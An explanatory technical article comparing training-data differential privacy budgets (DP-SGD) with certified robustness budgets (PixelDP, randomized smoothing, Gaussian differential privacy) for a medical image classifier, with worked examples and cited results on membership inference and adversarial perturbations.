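# Setting a training-data privacy budget and a certified robustness budget for the same neural network

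## What each budget protects and what it counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomized computation can depend on any one part of its input. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics on databases of personal records. Machine learning researchers have since applied it to the training of neural networks, where it limits what the finished model reveals about any single training record. They have also applied it to individual predictions, where it limits how far the output can shift when someone slightly alters the input. This second limit can certify that the predicted class will not change.

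Both guarantees rely on random noise, and each budget is a pair of numbers that sets how strong the guarantee is. The training privacy budget (ε, δ) bounds how much one training record can change the distribution of the trained model. The robustness budget (ε_r, δ_r) bounds how much a perturbation up to a stated size can change the output distribution for one input. Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee, but usually also more noise and lower accuracy.

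### Two attacks on a clinic's classifier

Suppose a clinic trains a neural network on its patients' chest X-rays and lets doctors elsewhere submit images for a diagnosis.

In a membership inference attack, an outsider who has a copy of someone's X-ray submits it to a diagnostic model to find out whether that person was a patient at the hospital that supplied the training data. The outsider looks at how confident the diagnosis is, because models tend to be slightly more confident about images they trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on each of seven clinical datasets and measured how well the attack worked on each patient. Averaged over all records, it did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients it succeeded almost every time. This group was larger for larger models. On a dermatology dataset,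 about one in ten patients faced a near-perfect attack when the model was a vision transformer, while none did when it was a small convolutional network.

The harm from revealing that someone is in the training set depends on who else is in it. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes the same point about addiction treatment programmes, and adds that if the data cover a whole population, as a census does, everyone's membership is already known.

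A different attacker might want a scan misdiagnosed. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in ophthalmology, describes a hypothetical motive from earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues. Official guidelines often require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets set criteria, so someone who wants the procedure covered has a reason to alter a borderline image to make the patient appear to qualify.

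The change need not be visible. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, fine-tuned DenseNet121, a common architecture for chest X-rays, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They then shifted each pixel by at most 2.1% of the intensity range, in whichever direction increased the network's error. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The study used only 600 training images and 150 test images, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but other work also reports large drops. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites perturbations of size 0.004 that cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. The attacker may not need to tailor the change to each image. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*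 describes a single noise pattern that corrupts the features a pathology model extracts from many different tissue images.

### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure that outputs a network's parameters. Let D and D′ be adjacent datasets, which for the moment means that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

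Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

To apply the formula to membership inference, let D contain the patient and D′ not, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "yes, this patient was in the data". The left side is the chance of a correct yes, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false alarm. If we ignore δ, an attacker who tolerates false alarms 1% of the time detects a true member at most 2.7% of the time when ε = 1, and at most 20% when ε = 3. When ε = 5, the definition places almost no limit on that attacker.

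The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it does not stop the model from revealing general facts. If the clinic's data link smoking to a certain shadow on the lung, anyone can apply that link to a smoker who has never visited the clinic without breaching differential privacy.

Adjacency determines which pairs of datasets the guarantee must make hard to tell apart, and researchers define it in several ways. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset contains one more record than the other. Under replace-one (or substitute) adjacency, both have the same size and one record differs. Zero-out adjacency replaces a record with a blank that contributes nothing. The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) justifies zero-out adjacency on the grounds that when adjacent datasets differ in size, the size itself becomes a secret, which complicates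 the analysis.

Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so applying the inequality twice turns (ε, δ) under add-or-remove into (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replace-one. A model with an add-or-remove ε of 3 may therefore guarantee only ε = 6 against someone who already knows that a patient is in the data and wants to learn the diagnosis attached to the scan. Most software libraries for private training compute ε under add-or-remove, according to *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built attacks that try to tell which of two records a model trained on, and measured more leakage than the add-or-remove figure allows, though never more than the replace-one figure. They also found that, for the usual training algorithm, computing the replace-one budget directly gives a smaller value than the doubling rule.

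To meet the definition, an algorithm adds noise in proportion to the computation's sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest change in output between two adjacent inputs. The number of pneumonia cases in the clinic's files has sensitivity 1 because one record can change it by at most one. The Laplace mechanism adds noise at scale Δ/ε from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. It achieves δ = 0 because shifting the distribution's curve by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

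The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε,

which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε up to 1. The tails of a normal curve fall faster, so far from the centre the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit, and δ covers those rare outcomes. Neural networks nearly always call for the Gaussian version. It measures the sensitivity of a vector by Euclidean length, whereas the Laplace mechanism uses the sum of absolute changes, which can be far larger when the vector has millions of entries.

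Differentially private computations can be combined into a larger private procedure, which makes differential privacy practical for something as long as a training run. By the post-processing property, no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. If the clinic trains its parameters privately, it can use them to make any number of predictions without increasing ε. Under composition, privacy loss accumulates each time the same data is used. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values.

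Group privacy extends the bound to several records at once, with ε growing in proportion to the number of records and δ growing faster. This matters for patients with more than one scan. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with a budget of ε = 1 per record, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the per-record bound would permit. This is consistent with the bound, which covers a single record rather than all of a patient's records. A clinic that wants to protect patients has to set the budget per patient.

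### Training with DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, an algorithm that controls each record's influence during training. The paper explains that adding noise only to the final parameters fails because no useful bound is known on how strongly they depend on one record, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small random batch of training data.

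1. Start from random parameters.
2. Form a batch by including each record independently with a small probability q.
3. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, that is, the direction in parameter space that most increases the error on that record.
4. Clip each gradient. If its Euclidean length exceeds a bound C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
5. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρC to every coordinate. The factor ρ is the gradient noise multiplier.
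6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for T steps, then compute the total (ε, δ) from q, ρ and T.

Clipping each record's gradient to a length of at most C bounds the sensitivity of the summed gradient. Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the scan. Replacing a record can change it by 2C, because the old and new gradients can both have length C and point in opposite directions. This is why the zero-out and replace-one rules differ by a factor of two. Ordinary training sometimes clips too, but it may do so after averaging the batch, which would not cap any one patient's contribution.

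Sampling batches at random also strengthens privacy. A record that enters only one batch in a hundred is harder to detect, provided the attacker cannot see which batches contained it. The privacy losses from thousands of steps must then be combined, and a loose method overstates the total. For a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from the best general composition theorem of the time and ε ≈ 1.26 from their moments accountant, which tracks the particular shape of the noise. Both values are upper bounds for the same training run, so part of the size of a reported ε comes from the accounting method.

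For efficiency, programmers tend to shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but the privacy analysis assumes that each record enters each batch independently. The computed ε then applies to a different algorithm from the one they ran.

The attacker in this analysis knows the training procedure, sees the parameters, and may control every record except the one under attack. Protecting against such a strong attacker reduces accuracy. According to the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the loss may fall hardest on patient groups with few records. Knolle and colleagues found that such groups are often already the most vulnerable to membership inference.

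### Altered inputs and the certified radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a different, wrong answer. If an image x is a list of pixel values, the change α is another list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any pixel. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length of α, and the so-called 0-norm counts the altered pixels, which suits an attack such as a sticker on a road sign. All changes of size at most r form the norm ball of radius r. A classifier f is robust at x within that ball if f(x + α) = f(x) for every α in it.

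Norms are not interchangeable, because the same change can be small in one and large in another. The X-ray attack by Gabriel and Yusuf has an ∞-norm of 0.021. Their images have 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or about 150,000 values, and changing every value by 0.021 gives a 2-norm of about 8. A guarantee for 2-norm changes of up to 1 would not cover a change that large.

A certified radius R is a distance from an input within which a proof rules out any change in the predicted class, whatever method the attacker uses. Testing a model against known attacks can't provide this guarantee, because it can only show that the model fails. R is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023), like most of the field, reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs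 that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

Differential privacy enters through a change of what counts as the database. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, keeps the inequality above and changes only adjacency: two images are adjacent when they lie within a chosen distance L of each other in some norm. For 2-norm changes, Gaussian noise with standard deviation

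σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ_r)) · Δ · L/ε_r

gives an (ε_r, δ_r) guarantee for ε_r up to 1. Here Δ is the most that the computation before the noise can stretch a unit change in the image, so Δ = 1 if the noise goes directly onto the pixels. With σ fixed, doubling L doubles ε_r, which is group privacy again in a different setting. If the average score of the leading class over many noisy copies is far enough ahead of the others, no change of size L can overturn it. Randomized smoothing, the more common method today, predicts the class that wins most often over noisy copies and certifies a radius in a similar way.

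Gabriel and Yusuf tested a defence they call Gaussian smoothing, which blurs each altered X-ray once, and accuracy dropped further, to 34.7%. This result does not bear on randomized smoothing, which adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote instead of blurring it.

### The two budgets side by side

| | Training privacy budget (ε, δ) | Robustness budget (ε_r, δ_r) |
|---|---|---|
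| Computation it covers | The whole training run, from dataset to parameters | One prediction, from input to class scores |
| What is random | The choice of batches and the noise on the gradients | The noise on the input or on an early layer |
| What counts as adjacent | Two datasets that differ in one record (replaced, or added or removed) | Two inputs one unit of distance apart, or L units after rescaling |
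| When the noise is drawn | At every training step, and never again after release | Afresh for each noisy copy, at every prediction |
| The attacker | Sees the parameters, may know all the other records, wants to learn about one | Alters the input at test time, wants a different prediction |
| What failure means | The model gives away a patient's presence or data | The predicted class changes within the certified radius |

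Composition applies only to the privacy budget. Each step of DP-SGD uses the patients' records again and adds to ε. A smoothed prediction may use hundreds of noisy copies of the same scan, but Lecuyer and colleagues do not multiply ε_r by the number of copies, because they are not trying to hide the scan. They use the copies only to estimate the model's average output, and the guarantee applies to that average.

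The two δ terms differ even more, although they occupy the same place in the same inequality. In training, Wu and colleagues describe δ as the probability of a catastrophic failure of privacy. A procedure that publishes each patient's record in full with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. A clinic with 10,000 records could then publish an average of 500 of them at δ = 0.05, and one at δ = 1/10,000. DP-SGD does not leak in this all-or-nothing way, but the definition alone allows it, so δ has to be far below one over the number of records. Abadi and colleagues call for a δ smaller than that fraction. Knolle and colleagues set δ equal to it in their experiments, which is the largest value one could defend.

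For a prediction, δ_r can be thousands of times larger without doing such damage. Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the rare outcomes that δ_r covers can move an average score by at most δ_r. PixelDP's test allows for that worst case by requiring an extra lead of (1 + e^(ε_r))δ_r from the winning class. Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with ε_r = 1 and δ_r = 0.05, which makes the extra lead about 0.19. The large δ_r let them use less noise, because the factor √(2 ln(1.25/δ_r)) is about 2.5 at δ_r = 0.05 and would be about 4.8 at 10⁻⁵. Their test is exact for any δ_r. The only chance of a false certificate comes from estimating the averages with finitely many noisy copies, and more copies can make that chance arbitrarily small.

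Lecuyer and colleagues called their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting a training set. Their training procedure gives the patients in the data no privacy guarantee, and a privately trained model is not guaranteed to resist altered inputs. Either protection can also worsen the problem the other addresses. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust to adversarial examples than the same models trained without it, probably because clipping and noise slow convergence and leave rougher decision boundaries. It also cites tests by Song and colleagues in which all six defences against adversarial examples made membership inference more successful.

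## How noise at inference becomes a certificate

Suppose the clinic's classifier gives a scan an average pneumonia score of 0.9 over many noisy copies. To certify the prediction, the clinic has to know how much an attacker's alteration of the scan could lower that average and raise the average for another class. PixelDP bounds both changes with the differential privacy inequality. A later analysis, specific to Gaussian noise, gives a much larger certified radius for the same noise and scores.

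### PixelDP's test

Let A(x) be the network's random class scores for an image x, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the noise makes A (ε_r, δ_r)-differentially private for changes of size up to L. The definition then limits how much the probability of any event can shift, including the event that the pneumonia score exceeds some threshold t. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve Pr[score > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore integrated the inequality over t and obtained a bound on averages. For every class k and every change α of size at most L,

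E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^(ε_r) · E[A_k(x + α)] + δ_r.

The bound also holds with x and x + α swapped. Let s_A be the average score of the leading class and s_B the highest average among the others. After the attack, the leading class keeps at least (s_A − δ_r)/e^(ε_r), and no other class rises above e^(ε_r) · s_B + δ_r. The label is safe if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

s_A > e^(2ε_r) · s_B + (1 + e^(ε_r)) · δ_r.

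The factor 2 accounts for the fact that one alteration can lower the leader's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. With ε_r = 1 and δ_r = 0.05, a runner-up score of 0.05 requires a leader score above 0.56. If the runner-up scores 0.1, the leader must score above 0.92, which is impossible because the scores add up to 1, so that prediction can't be certified at size L.

### Where the noise goes

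The designer can add the noise to the pixels or further inside the network. Because of the post-processing property, the guarantee also holds for everything computed after the noise, provided no connection lets the clean image bypass it. Only the layers before the noise need analysis, because their sensitivity determines how much noise is needed.

The sensitivity is 1 if the noise is added to the pixels. If it is added after a first linear layer, the sensitivity to 2-norm changes is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For noise added deeper, the designer can multiply the bounds of successive layers, but the product becomes looser with each layer, and some common layers, such as batch normalization, have no useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early.

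Training can also void the guarantee when the noise is added inside the network rather than to the pixels. Gradient descent can enlarge the weights before the noise until the signal is much larger than the noise. This increases the sensitivity, while the noise's standard deviation stays at σ. PixelDP prevents this by rescaling those weights after each training step to keep their sensitivity at or below 1. Training without noise would be sound in theory, but in the PixelDP experiments it gave almost no certified accuracy because the network had never learned to classify noisy inputs.

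Lecuyer and colleagues avoided retraining a large classifier from scratch for ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with the noise inside it, then attached it to the front of an existing Inception classifier and fine-tuned the combination. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3% for a network built to resist changes of size 0.1, and to 37.7% for size 1.

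### Estimating the scores and sizing the certificate

No one can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so PixelDP estimates it from n noisy copies and allows for the error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a margin of

√(ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n))

on each side, where K is the number of classes and η the confidence that all the margins hold together. The test then uses the lower end for the leading class and the upper end for the others. With 10 classes, 300 copies and 95% confidence the margin is 0.10, so an observed 0.9 against 0.1 counts only as 0.8 against 0.2. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a certificate typically needed about 300 copies, which made a prediction 42 times slower on their hardware. A plain prediction without a certificate needed about 25.

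The designer chooses a size of input change, L, before training. L and the target values of ε_r and δ_r together set the noise σ. The size that the network certifies for a particular image can differ from L. At prediction time σ is fixed, and the procedure searches for the largest change, L_max, at which the test still passes for that image's scores. L_max is therefore large for a clear-cut scan and small or zero for a doubtful one.

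The choice of L still limits what the network can certify. The classical formula for Gaussian noise holds only for ε_r up to 1, so a network built with ε_r = 1 and δ_r = 0.05 can never certify more than about 1.45L, even if every noisy copy gets a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy at perturbation sizes up to 0.03. The network built for L = 0.1 then led until the one built for L = 0.3 overtook it at about 0.14.

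### The tighter Gaussian radius

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise on the pixels counts votes instead of averaging scores. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy votes for the leading class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with a 2-norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

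can alter the winner. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the other way, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The proof uses the classifier that the attack would hurt most. When the attacker moves the image by a vector of length r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among classifiers that give the leading class a share p_A of the original cloud, that class loses the most votes under the one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attack. The class's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two shares are equal when r = R.

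That worst classifier is consistent with everything the clinic knows, so p_A and p_B alone can't justify a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues call the result tight in this sense. Proving a larger radius for a particular network would require knowing more about it than its votes.

In practice, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They abstain if the lower limit on p_A is one half or less. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the clinic can only conclude that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

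For given vote shares, more noise raises R, but it also makes the votes less decisive. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, increasing σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from zero to 22%. A later section describes how a privately trained model may respond differently to σ.

### One prediction certified both ways

This example uses σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and assumes no estimation error. The noise is added to the pixels, and the votes serve as PixelDP's scores.

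The Gaussian formula gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The first PixelDP calculation uses δ_r = 10⁻⁵, a value one might carry over from training. The test would pass for ε_r up to about 1.10, but the noise formula holds only up to ε_r = 1. At that value, the certified size is σ · ε_r/√(2 ln(1.25/δ_r)) = 0.5/4.84 = 0.103.

A larger δ_r makes the denominator smaller but requires a bigger lead. Cohen and colleagues rewrote PixelDP's guarantee so that one can search for the best trade-off. In this example, the best trade-off is near ε_r = 0.94 and δ_r = 0.07, which raises the size to 0.195. The pair can be chosen after seeing the scores because the same noise satisfies all these pairs.

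The remaining gap comes partly from PixelDP's test and partly from its noise formula, which is only an upper bound. A third calculation separates the two by keeping the test but using the exact value for Gaussian noise. With ε_r = 0, δ_r is the largest change in the probability of any event, which is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 for a shift of length r. The test requires a lead of more than 2δ_r. The lead here is 0.8, so δ_r must be below 0.4, which gives a size of 0.52. Most of the gap therefore comes from the noise formula.

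The rest comes from using one pair (ε_r, δ_r) for every event. At a shift of 0.52, some event's probability drops by 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3, but a class that starts at 0.9 can fall only to 0.59. The Gaussian result takes the starting probability into account.

| How the radius is computed | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP, δ_r = 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 |
| PixelDP, best ε_r and δ_r | 0.195 |
| PixelDP's test with the exact Gaussian bound | 0.52 |
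| Gaussian result | 0.64 |

For 2-norm attacks with Gaussian noise on the pixels, there is no reason to use PixelDP's formula. It is still useful for other noise distributions and for scores that are not votes.

### A comparison on vision transformers

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, compared the two approaches on vision transformers, a newer kind of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each into a vector with a linear layer called the patch embedding, and relates the patches to one another through attention. They trained two small transformers with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, each for 400 passes over the data. One had Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2537 added to the pixels and used the standard smoothing certificate. The other had Laplace noise added after the patch embedding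 and used a PixelDP-style certificate.

The two models predicted about equally well, but their certified accuracy diverged quickly as the radius grew.

| | Gaussian noise on the pixels | Laplace noise after the patch embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the averaged prediction | 81.57% | 81.14% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.02 | 77.63% | 69.27% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.03 | 77.01% | 64.41% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.05 | 75.75% | 51.65% |

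The models differ in the noise distribution, where the noise is added, and the certificate, so the 24-point gap at 0.05 doesn't measure the effect of the certificates alone. Raising the number of noisy copies from 300 to 1,000 lifted the Laplace model to 56.30%, so having too few copies explains only a little of the gap. Each model was trained only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

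The Laplace model also needed two repairs before it could be included. Yan and colleagues placed the noise before attention because attention has no simple bound on how much it can amplify a change in its input. When they tried adding the noise after the first attention block, accuracy stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they added. The network had learned to compensate for the noise, and without a sensitivity bound they could not certify robustness.

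The first repair changed how the weights of the patch embedding were limited. Laplace noise ordinarily needs a bound on sensitivity in the 1-norm, the sum of absolute changes. The bound inherited from PixelDP adds up the weights for every position in a patch, as though changing one pixel could affect all of them, so it greatly overstates the sensitivity when patches do not overlap. Forcing this bound down to 1 shrank the weights about 123 times more than limiting the largest singular value would have. With the weights shrunk this much, accuracy at the lowest noise level was 28.87%, compared with 92.92% for the same network without noise. Using the exact 1-norm sensitivity raised the noisy network's accuracy to 70.83%, and limiting the largest singular value raised it to 85.50%.

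That change left the model without a valid certificate, because the singular value bounds changes in the 2-norm and the usual Laplace guarantee needs the 1-norm. Converting one to the other costs a factor of √d, where d is the number of values that receive noise, and here that factor is about 111. Yan and colleagues instead adapted an existing result that bounds the privacy loss directly. If the 2-norm change before the noise is at most S and the Laplace noise has scale b, then

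ε_r = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ_r)),

whatever the value of d. At ε_r = 1 and δ_r = 0.05 this still requires noise with 1.47 times the standard deviation that the Gaussian mechanism needs. Yan and colleagues accordingly recommend Gaussian noise when only 2-norm robustness matters, and say that outperforming pixel smoothing was not their aim.

Yan and colleagues also found that certified accuracy can mislead. To strengthen the certificates, they trained some models on adversarial examples as well as noise. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, one such model collapsed and gave every image the same label. A constant classifier never changes its prediction, so it certifies every image at every radius, and its certified accuracy equals the share of images with that label, here 19.6%. At a large radius, this can exceed the certified accuracy of a model that does distinguish digits but certifies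 only a few images. They advise always reporting ordinary accuracy alongside certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where training did not collapse, adding adversarial examples raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 32.67% to 43.37%.

### Gaussian differential privacy as a common scale

Cohen and colleagues chose the name "randomized smoothing" over PixelDP partly because their proof did not use differential privacy. But a different form of differential privacy gives the same radius, and it also lets us express the training budget and the inference noise in the same unit.

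Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, start from an observer who sees one output and has to decide which of two adjacent inputs produced it. The observer can make a false alarm or a miss, and reducing the rate of one increases the rate of the other. A full privacy guarantee is a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. A single pair (ε, δ) describes only part of that curve.

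For Gaussian noise one number describes the whole curve. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling two adjacent inputs apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1, from a single draw. Adding Gaussian noise gives

μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise.

Dong and colleagues also give the exact conversion to the older notation. The same algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0, with

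δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

They describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, because at μ = 3 an observer can keep both error rates to about 7%.

At inference, two images a distance R apart remain that far apart when noise of size σ is added to their pixels, so protecting a radius R means tolerating μ = R/σ. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) showed that a prediction can tolerate a μ of up to half of Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) before its top class might change. Setting R/σ equal to this limit gives Cohen and colleagues' formula exactly. In the worked example, the prediction tolerates μ = 0.64/0.5 = 1.28.

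In training, one step of DP-SGD on the full dataset has μ = C/(ρC) = 1/ρ under add-or-remove adjacency, where C is the clipping bound and ρ is the noise multiplier. A Gaussian mechanism that meets ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ ≈ 0.72. If this μ holds for the whole training run, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate detects a member at most 5.4% of the time. The pair (3, 10⁻⁵) alone only limits that detection rate to about 20%.

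Many different curves pass through the point ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵, so a certificate for that point alone does not establish μ = 0.72. DP-SGD samples its batches at random, so its curve is not exactly Gaussian. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined curve of many steps approaches the Gaussian one under suitable conditions, so μ is a good approximation for long runs but not a strict bound.

With that caution, both values of μ measure how well an observer who sees one output could tell which of two adjacent inputs produced it. The inference noise in the example hides less than the training noise does. In the older notation, μ = 1.28 would be ε ≈ 5.85 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a weak budget by the standards of private training.

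In training, the designer wants a small μ because any leak harms the patient. At inference, μ is what a prediction can tolerate, so for a given σ a larger value means a larger certified radius. A prediction that wins 99.9% of the votes against 0.1% can tolerate μ = 3.09, which would be alarming in training. The clinic's larger μ at inference therefore doesn't make the robustness guarantee weak, and the clinic doesn't need to lower it to 0.72. The training and inference values of μ also rest on different adjacency rules, so their sum has no meaning.

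### Several noisy steps in one prediction

The noisy copies that estimate a vote do not use up any μ, just as they do not add to ε_r. The situation changes when a single vote depends on several noisy views of the same image. Each view gives the attacker another way to influence the result, and the costs combine as

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

For views with noise σ₁, σ₂ and so on, Lyu and colleagues derived the radius

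R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)).

Two noisy views with σ = 0.5 each give the same certified radius as one view with σ = 0.354. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that radius is 0.45, compared with 0.64 for a single view with σ = 0.5. To keep 0.64, each view needs σ = 0.707. Two views in which the second may depend on the result of the first give the same radius as two independent noisy copies averaged into one. Lyu and colleagues point out that adapting to the input therefore does not reduce the certified radius.

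They used this freedom against attackers who may change every pixel by a small amount, the ∞-norm case. Ordinary smoothing needs a lot of noise here because the 2-norm of such a change can be large. In their method, a first network takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that dims the irrelevant parts. The attacker can then affect fewer pixels, so the second step needs less noise. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by up to 15 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 benchmark designed to favor masking, while certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 points. Masking doesn't reduce the noise needed against 2-norm attacks, because the attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that the mask keeps.

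*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Each step in their method nudges the model's current guess towards the real image and then adds fresh noise, which makes the step a small Gaussian mechanism. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) also uses μ for diffusion sampling, because (ε, δ) bounds become loose over so many steps.

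The diffusion model sets the noise at each step based on what came before, so the designer does not know each step's privacy parameter in advance. Shpilevskiy and colleagues therefore use a privacy filter, which fixes a total μ beforehand and allows further steps only while the sum of the squared parameters stays within μ². Once the budget runs out, the model finishes the image without using the original again, so those steps count as post-processing. The certified radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise σ, where the budget for a change of unit size is 1/σ². The printed algorithm starts the budget at 1/σ instead, which appears to be a mistake. At σ = 2, someone who implemented it literally would use twice the intended budget and report radii that are too large.

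The results on 250 ImageNet images were mixed. The table shows the share of images that each method classified correctly and certified at a radius above zero.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise once, denoise in one step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Many unguided denoising steps, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

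With 250 images, the lead of guided over unguided denoising at σ = 2 amounts to two images.

Some two-stage designs don't have to combine their μ values this way. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev use one smoothed model to choose σ for each image and a second to classify the image with that σ. A small σ works best at small radii and a large σ at large ones, so a single value for all images is a compromise. The first stage passes on only the winner of its vote, and the clinic can certify that this winner stays the same throughout a radius R_σ. Within that radius σ is constant, and the second stage has its usual radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, and the error probabilities of the two estimates add up. If the first stage instead passed on a fresh noisy view each time, its μ would have to be combined with the second stage's.

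Sun and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% to 20% in relative terms, at radii from 0.5 to 1, over earlier methods that adapt σ to the image. Their method takes about 60% more computation at inference than standard smoothing.

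## Training privately, then smoothing: two separate noise sources

The clinic could train its network with DP-SGD and then apply randomized smoothing. Both guarantees would be valid, but the certified radii would be close to useless, because a network trained only on clean scans rarely classifies noisy ones consistently. The usual remedy is to train on noisy copies of the images, but it is difficult to keep those copies from revealing more about the patient.

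DP-CERT, a method by Wu and colleagues, solves this with a small change to DP-SGD. It adds random noise to the training images, to the gradients, and to the input at inference. Only the gradient noise counts towards the training privacy budget, and only the inference noise counts towards the certified radius. The noise on the training images helps the network learn to classify noisy inputs.

### The DP-CERT procedure

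Training can start from random parameters or from a network pretrained on public images. DP-CERT then follows DP-SGD except in how it computes each record's gradient.

1. Draw a random batch, as in DP-SGD.
2. For each record in the batch, keep the original image and make K noisy copies, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The copies keep the original's label.
3. Compute a gradient for each of the K + 1 versions and average them, which leaves one gradient per record.
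4. Clip this average to a length of at most C.
5. Sum the clipped averages, add the gradient noise, update the parameters and compute (ε, δ), all as in DP-SGD.
6. After training, classify new images by randomized smoothing with the same σ.

The published pseudocode differs slightly at step 5, where it divides the noisy sum by the number of records actually drawn. That number depends on the data, and the privacy analysis does not cover it, so dividing by the expected batch size is safer.

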